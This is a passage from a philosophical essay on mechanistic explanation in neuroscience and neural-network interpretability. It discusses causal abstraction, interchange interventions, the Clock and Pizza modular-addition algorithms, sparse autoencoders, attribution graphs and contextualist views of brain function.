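where φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. Parallel movement (φ = π) is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up, so the equation predicts the switch. But φ describes the fingers' movement, which is what needs explaining, and neither a nor b stands for a particular muscle or neuron. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes the phenomenon without explaining it.

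Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, attributes a second demand to them, that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail. Ross disputes both demands. The second is much harder to defend than the first, because how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose.

In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) objects that 3M excludes some good explanations in neuroscience. Neurons in many brain areas and species seem to *normalise* their responses. Each neuron's response is roughly its input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to the neuron and its neighbours. Suppose the constant is 10 and two neurons receive inputs of 20 and 10. Their responses are 20/40 = 0.5 and 10/40 = 0.25. If a brighter image makes both inputs ten times larger, the responses rise only to 200/310 ≈ 0.65 and 100/310 ≈ 0.32. The first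 neuron still responds twice as strongly as the second, and neither exceeds its limited range.

Different neural circuits probably do this division in different ways, so the model doesn't describe any one mechanism. Chirimuuta argues that it explains by showing why the computation encodes information efficiently. This does seem to explain why so many systems normalise their responses, though not how any of them does it. A model that explains only why they do it can fail 3M without being defective. Piccinini and Craver would add that the computation still limits which mechanisms are possible, because the circuit's parts must be able to carry out the division.

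Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, keep the mapping requirement but revise it so that it can apply to artificial neural networks used as models of the brain. Such a network leaves out nearly all of a neuron's biology. Each unit calculates

output = N(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the a's and b are constants, and N is a simple nonlinear function. Cao and Yamins point out that experimenters already use the same abstraction when they record only how often a neuron fires. Their version, 3M++, first requires that a model be "runnable", so that what remains after the abstraction is enough to produce the behaviour. It also changes what counts as a match. No two monkeys have brains that correspond neuron by neuron, so scientists need some transformation to compare their recordings. A model should map onto a brain by the same principles that scientists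 use to map one brain onto another.

By this standard, Cao and Yamins conclude that some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the primate visual system. Their conclusion depends heavily on which transformations they allow, because a flexible enough one could make very different systems seem to match. The same problem arises when researchers try to explain the network itself. Separately trained networks rarely match unit by unit either, so researchers need to decide which differences matter.

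### A network that adds by rotating

One of the most complete functional analyses of a trained network is by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it learned to answer the rest correctly only after much more training, a delay known as "grokking".

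Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as positions on a circle. At frequency k, the number a is at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a makes k complete turns and returns to the same position, so the network never has to divide by 113. The table shows what each stage does with the two inputs, a and b.

| Stage | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Embedding | cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) |
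| Attention and MLP | cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) |
| Output weights | A score of cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c |

The embedding can simply store a sine and a cosine for each number. The middle stage then has to add the two angles, which it can do by multiplying and combining the stored values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

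The attention heads and the MLP carry out these multiplications approximately. The output stage uses a similar identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate answer, training can store them in the output weights. This stage then only has to calculate a weighted sum.

The score is highest, at 1, when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true only of the right answer. One frequency would leave a very small margin, however. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998 for 100 and 50. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while 38 scores

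0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 ≈ −2.0

The evidence comes from every stage of the network. The embedding and output weights consisted mostly of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and a single frequency largely accounted for how most of the MLP's neurons responded to a and b. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network performed much worse, whereas removing all the others made it slightly better. They also saw the algorithm develop gradually during training, well before the network started answering new pairs correctly.

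This analysis does well by Cummins's measures. Storing a sine is much simpler than adding with remainders, and quite different in kind, so much of the explanation has to come from how the parts are organised. The analysis also leaves out what the parts are made of, in that it doesn't matter which neurons multiply which cosines. Even the frequencies vary between training runs without changing the procedure.

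### Another way to do the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the procedure above the "Clock" and the alternative the "Pizza". Both start by placing the two numbers on a circle. The Pizza then takes the point halfway between them, which needs only addition:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

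(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

If the numbers are at 40 and 80 degrees, the midpoint is in the direction of 60 degrees, and doubling that gives 120, the sum of the angles. The MLP can do something close to the doubling with simple functions such as absolute values. But the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart, and if they are exactly opposite it has no direction at all. The Pizza's score for a candidate answer is therefore

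|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

so it depends on the difference between a and b as well as on their sum. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues could use this dependence to tell the algorithms apart. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks forced to give both numbers equal attention learned the Pizza. Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one to the other, and some networks ran several copies of both. Both kinds of network answered correctly, so no one could have told from the final answers alone which algorithm a network used.

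Later work suggests that whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different may depend on how much detail we include. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which combines several approximate clues to the remainder. Even if this is true, the two could still differ. We need the version that mentions the midpoint to explain why a network is less confident about some pairs of numbers, but that detail may be better left out when explaining what networks that learn this task have in common.

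### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Nanda and colleagues had a detailed hypothesis about the computation before they removed anything, and it predicted which removals would do harm. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows what can happen without such a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against the truth.

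"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which each of the chip's 3,510 transistors was disabled in turn to see whether the chip could still run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for just one game. No transistor has the function of running Donkey Kong, though, so it would be wrong to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". Transistors make up small circuits that do things like adding binary digits, and a game may fail without a certain transistor only because it uses an operation that the other games don't.

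These results include double dissociations, since one transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and the reverse is true of another. The pattern correctly suggests that the games don't depend on exactly the same things, but it doesn't show what those things do. Jonas and Kording chose games as the behaviours to test, so their lesions could only sort transistors by game. To discover an adder, they would have needed to break the games down into simpler capacities first and then test for those. Researchers who ablate a language model's neurons and record which benchmarks suffer face much the same limitation.

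### Networks described without their hardware

The explanation of the addition network describes sines, weights and neurons, but not the chip the network runs on. There is usually no physical object for each neuron, because the computer runs the network by multiplying large tables of numbers. The same network could also run on different hardware. Some mechanists might therefore deny that a network is a mechanism, because they expect a complete explanation to describe the physical parts.

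Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives two arguments for treating networks as mechanisms anyway. The first is that a functional description still constrains the hardware, which must be able to take on enough distinct states, keep them apart and change them in the right ways. Many physical systems could do this, but a heap of sand couldn't. Rabiza accepts Piccinini and Craver's term "mechanism sketches" for the resulting explanations, but holds that they contain enough detail for most work on explaining AI.

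The second argument is that a computing system is a functional mechanism, which we can define by what its components are for. A Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, has a tape that stores symbols and a device that moves along it, reading and writing. These components are organised, and what they do explains the machine's computations even if nobody builds it. Rabiza argues that the same is true of a network's components. Both arguments seem stronger for a network that somebody is running, because something physical is then storing and changing the numbers. An unimplemented Turing machine doesn't cause anything, so calling it a mechanism is a looser use of the word.

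Calling every such explanation a sketch also obscures the difference between leaving out part of the algorithm and leaving out the hardware. An account of the addition network that said only "it adds the numbers on a circle" would have a gap, because it would fit both the Clock and the Pizza. Filling the gap requires looking at the network's activations and weights. A full description of the Clock has no such gap, even if it omits the hardware, and listing the transistors wouldn't make it any clearer how the network adds. This favours Weiskopf's view that going down a level answers a new question. But which level the weights belong to depends on the question, since they can be the lower level when it is about an algorithm and the parts to be explained when it is about a particular network.

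Rabiza allows that hardware sometimes matters. If a large language model answers slowly on a smartphone, the explanation may be that the phone has too little memory, and the network's weights could be exactly the same as on a faster machine.

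## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed set of functions

A functional analysis of a network is a proposal that the network computes certain intermediate quantities and combines them in a certain order. The account of the network that adds by rotating was unusually easy to check because its sines and cosines show up plainly in the weights. Most networks need a more general test. One approach, known as causal abstraction, is to write the analysis as a small causal model, make matching changes to the model and the network, and see whether both respond alike. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this approach to explain what it means for a network, a brain or any other system to carry out a computation.

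### Matching changes in two models

In causal abstraction, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from those of other variables. To run the model, we start with the variables that depend on nothing and work forward. A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's function with a constant, as in Pearl's procedure. An *interchange intervention* is a hard intervention that sets the variable to the value it would have had on a different input. In a neural network, this is the same operation as activation patching. In causal abstraction, researchers also make the corresponding change in the simple model and use the result to predict what the network should do.

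Their example comes from a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. If we write each object as 0 or 1, and let square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false, the obvious algorithm is

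B₁ = [A₁ = A₂]

B₂ = [A₃ = A₄]

C = [B₁ = B₂]

Geiger and his co-authors compare this with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference between the first two objects, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference between the other two. A second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output is

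y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no". The paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, but the example works only if they are −0.99. With plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which wrongly means "no". The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) has the minus signs. The 0.99 terms are needed because objects can differ by different amounts. If p is 2 and q is 1, both pairs are mismatched, but without those terms the output would be 1, which wrongly means "no".

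To compare the two models, we need a translation. Each A corresponds to an x, and C is 1 when y is 0. B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, and is 1 when they are equal, which on any real input means that both are 0. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. If L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network, τ the translation of values and ω the translation of interventions, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

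τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention that has a translation. In other words, we should get the same result whether we run the altered network and translate what it did, or translate the alteration and run the algorithm.

The table shows one test. The input is (1, 0, 1, 0), so both pairs are mismatched. In the right-hand column, the experimenter has replaced h₁ and h₂ with the values they have when the first pair matches.

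| | Ordinary run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| h₃ and h₄ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| p and q | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Output y | 0 | 0.01 |
| Network's answer | Yes | No |
| B₁ and B₂ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | Yes | No |

The network's second answer is wrong about the objects, but the algorithm predicts this mistake. Every such test will succeed on this network, because with inputs of 0 and 1, p and q can only be 0 or 1. The output y is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they differ, regardless of which inputs the swapped values came from.

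The translation must cover only values that some input produces. Suppose an experimenter sets h₁ and h₂ to 5 and the second pair is mismatched. The two units are equal, so they count as a matching pair under the rule for B₁, and the algorithm outputs "no". But p is 10 and y is 0, so the network's output is "yes". This disagreement isn't evidence against the algorithm, because no input of 0s and 1s could put the network in that state.

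### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and there are usually too many possible swaps to try them all. Even with three shapes, the task has 81 inputs, which gives 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose one input to run and two more to supply values for B₁ and B₂. Researchers therefore usually try a sample and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

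*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a network always answers correctly, and researchers swap units that have no effect on its answer. The algorithm predicts a different answer only if the first pair matches in one input and not in the other. With random 0s and 1s this happens half the time, so the idle units would score 50 per cent. They would score 100 per cent if the researchers took every swapped value from an input that agreed with the original on whether the first pair matches.

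### Variables spread over several neurons

The hand-built network stores B₁ in two units that do nothing else, but trained networks usually mix their variables. Suppose one neuron holds u + v and another holds u − v. If u is 1 and v is 0, both neurons are at 1. To change u to 0 without changing v, an experimenter should recover u and v from the neurons, set u to 0, and convert the result back, which sets both neurons to 0. Setting only the first neuron to 0 would make u 0.5 and v −0.5.

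Geiger and his co-authors call such a change of variables a *translation* and require it to be reversible, so that it loses no information. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under some permitted translation. They report that earlier researchers couldn't find the algorithm for the two pairs in any sets of neurons in a trained network, but found it after rotating the space of activations.

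Researchers usually find the rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which starts with a random rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent until swaps in the rotated space have the effects the algorithm predicts. Because the search aims to match those predictions, a good score on the examples it used is weak evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. Researchers have to show that the algorithm was already in the network and wasn't introduced by the map.

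### Many circuits and algorithms that pass

Passing these tests would be more convincing if only one explanation could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked whether that was the case in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

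They first ran each possible part of the network as a separate network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values were consistent from layer to layer. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if we count only 2 as "on". The neurons in later layers rule out some readings, but in this network hundreds remained for each circuit.

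Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and then looking for neurons that matched it under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

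These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a circuit can qualify even if it contains unnecessary connections. Many of the 85 circuits may therefore be very similar. Some networks also contain several copies of a mechanism, as GPT-2's backup name movers suggest, and then two circuits can both be correct but incomplete. But this doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both match the same network perfectly, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

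The networks were also tiny. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but they could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem, although those layers had only three neurons each. A language model has to use the same neurons for thousands of tasks. That might rule out many more explanations than four logic gates did, but nobody has shown this.

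### Maps that do the network's work

Méloux and colleagues considered only simple readings of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map at all. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs it. The assumptions are that:

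1. the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
2. every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
3. every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce each possible output;
4. the network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order; and
5. the network gives the right answers.

The proof relies on the fact that a layer still contains everything about the input, so a complicated enough map can itself compute the values of the algorithm's variables. After the experimenter changes one of these variables, the reverse map can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The second and third assumptions guarantee that this is always possible.

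Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows what is wrong with such maps. It has two intermediate variables:

D₁ = [A₁ = A₂]

D₂ = the correct answer, computed from all four objects at once

The output copies D₂, so D₁ affects nothing. If we define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as [D₁ = D₂], then B₂ always equals [A₃ = A₄], and the circuit follows the three-step algorithm in these new variables. But to set B₁ to 0, an experimenter has to set D₁ to 0 and also rewrite the function for D₂ so that it gives 1 exactly when the second pair is mismatched, and only the rewriting changes the output.

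Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such maps in practice. In a small network trained on the two pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network does the comparison. Non-linear maps matched it nearly perfectly in every layer, so their results no longer indicated where the comparison happens. A non-linear map even achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

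They got a more striking result with language models and sentences such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. The algorithm they tested has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried, although these models can't complete the sentences and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The models only had to preserve the information about the names, and the map could compute the variable from it.

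None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since the theorem implies that a suitable one exists. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how easily researchers will fool themselves in a particular case, but the results with untrained language models show that they can do so with ordinary tools.

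Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping from a system's states to the program's states, then ordinary physical objects implement programs that nobody would attribute to them. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the program. Sutter and colleagues' result is harder to answer because causal abstraction already includes a requirement of this kind.

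### Features that keep splitting

If sparse autoencoders found the network's real units, researchers could avoid this problem by building explanations from those units and ignoring more contrived variables. Sparse autoencoders do find features without starting from a proposed algorithm, but those features depend on the random seed and on the autoencoder's size, meaning how many features it may use.

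Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Earlier researchers had noticed *feature splitting*, in which one feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

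To compare autoencoders of different sizes, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger one to a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction of the network's activations, it carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already there, which was then counted twice. In that case, they could remove the features it duplicated and use it in their place. They did this for one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of features four times, from 768 to 12,288. Each doubling brought both new features and replacements for old ones, so the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

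The larger autoencoders' features weren't atomic either. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A small autoencoder might learn those six features, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The training penalty favours the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. If the activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" and a "square" direction, each of length 1, the six-feature version needs two entries of size 1, for a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature can rebuild the same activation with one entry of size √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

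Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions the first had found. It split a feature for Einstein into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the directions overlap meaningfully, but not that GPT-2 ever uses the pieces separately. Someone also had to choose the second autoencoder's size, so its pieces may be no more final than the features it split. Leask and colleagues aren't sure that canonical units exist, and recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

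### What attribution graphs leave out

Researchers can still use features that aren't canonical to trace how a model reached an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) does this with *attribution graphs*, which show how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output on a single prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which stands in for the model's MLP layers. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to the output "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is effectively an interchange intervention, and it is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

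The graphs leave several things unexplained. They take the attention patterns from the original run as given, so they don't show why a head attended to one word and not another, which is the step that most needs explaining in the induction circuit. They also include "error" nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody knows what these represent. They leave out features that something kept inactive, even features that would have changed the answer. Each graph covers a single prompt, so a researcher has to compare many graphs to find out whether the model usually works that way. Anthropic's researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

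### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm than to establish which algorithm either one uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They approximate this by making variants of each network, altering only components outside its circuit for the task, so each variant should still work the same way as the original.

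They then ask whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means easier to convert by a linear map. If both networks work in the same way, the variant should win only about half the time. Sun and Toneva make this comparison once from each side, and let s be the average number of wins out of two. The score, which they call *congruity*, is

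1 − |s − 1|

The score is 1 if the variants win half the time (s = 1), 0.2 if they win 90 per cent of the time (s = 1.8), and 0 if they always win.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each procedure. Four procedures sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Scores were high between transformers with the same procedure. They averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method seems to detect degrees of similarity as well.

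They also tried it on the sentences about who received a gift. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. The average score was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If results like these hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a much larger one.

With this method, researchers don't have to choose an algorithm, but they still have to make the other choices. They need to know the circuit before they can alter what lies outside it, and Méloux and colleagues showed that a network can have many circuits. Researchers who measure similarity with linear maps also assume that networks with the same algorithm encode its variables in linearly related ways. A high similarity score between two models doesn't explain how either of them works.

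### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if researchers use only linear maps, as most already do. One reason for this restriction is that later parts of a network can easily read a linearly stored variable, so a linear map is more likely to find something the network uses. In the experiments on language models, the accuracy of linear maps also roughly followed the model's ability during training, whereas the most complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start.

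But a linear map can miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and his co-authors describe small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If position one has size 1, position two 0.1 and position three 0.01, a symbol that appears first and third has a total length of 1.01 along its direction. No linear map can separate the two positions. They know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but this is weak evidence that none exists if most researchers look only for linear variables. Linear maps can also make a network appear to carry out functions that it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps' accuracy sometimes exceeded the network's own, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

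Another approach is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with *probes*, small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. They tested how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels and measured how much accuracy improved with each increase in complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate was never settled. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. This would count against an explanation that identified one circuit but ignored a working duplicate of it.

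Some philosophers would restrict the maps by appealing to natural properties, or to an independent theory of what a system's internal states represent. Geiger and his co-authors prefer to keep the definition of implementation permissive and set a higher standard for explanations. They accept that the circuit with the idle D₁ implements the three-step algorithm, because the translation lets someone predict and control what the circuit does. But they don't think this makes the algorithm a good explanation of the circuit, because we nearly always want an explanation to cover cases we haven't yet examined.

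They illustrate this with a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. An explanation of a network should similarly hold for inputs that weren't used to find it, and ideally after further training. Geiger and his co-authors cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate a model's variables and could then predict how it would do on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

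Generalisation is the most promising of these restrictions, because a map can't have memorised the answers for inputs that weren't used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues' maps for the sentences about gifts fail this test, since they worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly when the names were new. Researchers must still decide how different the new inputs should be. Testing on new names seems fair if the algorithm is supposed to work for any name, but a map that fails on sentences in another language might still be right about English.

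### Whether there is one correct decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that a network must have a single correct decomposition. They find that much of the field assumes there is one. For instance, a review by Bereska and Gavves describes a search for "the true, disentangled features", and Sharkey and colleagues express the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints". Feature splitting looks like a failure only if we expect one set of features to be the real one.

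Williams and his co-authors argue mainly from the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the true level. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single activity when explaining a reflex, and can also explain the firing by ion channels. Williams and his co-authors conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Someone who wants to control a model's output may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to know how the model generalises.

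This answers feature splitting well, at least when a broad feature divides neatly into narrower ones. A feature for base64 and a feature for digits in base64 don't compete, just as a neuron and its ion channels don't. It answers Méloux and colleagues less well, because they held the purpose and the level of detail fixed. Their rival explanations describe the same neurons in the same network differently, so they can't all be useful descriptions at different levels.

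Méloux and colleagues are undecided about how much this matters. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues also compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. These seem to describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

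The comparison works only if the rival explanations of a network make the same predictions in every case. Two algorithms can match on every swap that researchers have tried and still predict different results for an untried swap, for noisier inputs, or for the network after more training. Further experiments can then decide between them. If no possible experiment could, it's hard to see what someone would be claiming by insisting on one over the other.

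The case for natural joints is therefore strongest where the parts make a difference that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. How much two groups of neurons affect each other is a fact about the network, just as the thickness of the wall is a fact about Simon's building. A pluralist can accept such facts and also accept that some decompositions are wrong. If an addition network uses the Pizza algorithm, someone who says it uses the Clock algorithm will be wrong about which sums it answers with the least confidence, whatever they wanted the explanation for.

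## Parts whose function changes with context, and explanations that do without parts

People who disagree about how to divide a network usually agree that it has parts with functions. Some philosophers deny that brains and other densely connected systems have such parts. If they are right, researchers who look for mechanisms in these systems may be seeking the wrong kind of explanation.

### The argument from complexity

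In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, and that neuroscience contains good explanations that use neither. Mechanists therefore have to stretch their account or admit that it has counterexamples.

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls this position holism and identifies three properties that motivate it. What a part does can depend on events outside it, on the timing of its interactions with other parts, and on the pattern of connections in the whole system. Holists accept that brains have parts and that some brain behaviour can be decomposed. They claim that decomposition fails for behaviour that involves these properties, which they think includes many cognitive capacities.

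The philosopher Charles Rathkopf makes a similar argument about networks in general. He argues that when a system is far from nearly decomposable, we can't predict the behavior of the whole by developing a theory of each subsystem and combining the theories. An explanation has to cite global properties instead, such as the average path length (the mean number of links on the shortest route between two nodes) or a node's *betweenness centrality* (the share of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through it).

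Suppose six towns form two triangles, joined by a single road. For a town at one end of that road, the other five towns make ten pairs, and in six of those pairs the shortest route from one town to the other passes through it, so its betweenness is 0.6. The four towns away from the joining road have a betweenness of 0. These differences explain where the traffic jams are, whatever the towns are like. If a second road between the triangles joined two of those four towns, the average path length would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5, and a disease would probably spread faster.

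### Atomism and contextualism

Burnston agrees that brains have all three properties, but he thinks they refute only a view he calls *atomism*. An atomist holds that we can specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and that these functions explain what the whole does, never the other way round. The part may still need the right conditions to do its job, as a muscle fibre needs a signal from a nerve to move a hand. But on this view, a change in conditions can stop a part from doing its job but can't give it a different one. Atomism is attractive because if every part has one fixed job, the only remaining question is how the system combines the parts.

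Burnston's alternative is *contextualism*. On this view, a brain is decomposable if researchers can specify what each area does in a given context, and if areas differ in how their functions vary across contexts.

Burnston's main example of an area with several functions is MT, a part of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. Experimenters later found that 94 per cent of its cells also respond to depth, and can do so when nothing is moving. The cells' responses predict how far away an animal judges something to be, and electrically stimulating the area can affect these judgements. Mostly the same cells respond to both motion and depth, so an atomist would struggle to divide MT into a motion area and a depth area. The atomist might instead look for a single description that covers both jobs, but Burnston thinks that any description broad enough, such as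 "processing visual information", would fit other areas equally well.

### Signals that share the same cells

If the same cells do different jobs, something has to determine which job they are doing, and the rest of the brain has to respond accordingly. Burnston thinks *multiplexing* is part of how this happens. Besides the firing of individual cells, each region of the brain has a background electrical rhythm made up of several frequencies. Suppose a cell fires ten times a second for both a light stimulus and a dark one, so its firing rate can't distinguish them. If it fires at the peaks of the rhythm for dark and at the troughs for light, other cells that are receptive only at the peaks will respond only to dark.

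Canolty and colleagues found something like this in the motor cortex of monkeys. The monkeys either reached for a target or moved a cursor through an electrode implanted among the cells used for reaching. The relation between a cell's firing and the background rhythm differed between the two tasks but was similar whenever a monkey repeated a task. Burnston concludes that the cells have a definite function in each context, moving the arm in one and the cursor in the other.

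Interactions between areas can also reveal a division of labour. Siegel and colleagues recorded brain activity in people judging which way dots were moving. Frontal and parietal areas synchronised their rhythms after people saw the dots and before they responded. The strength of this synchrony predicted whether people would be right, but not which direction they would choose. This suggests these areas help keep the evidence available, while others detect the motion or prepare the response.

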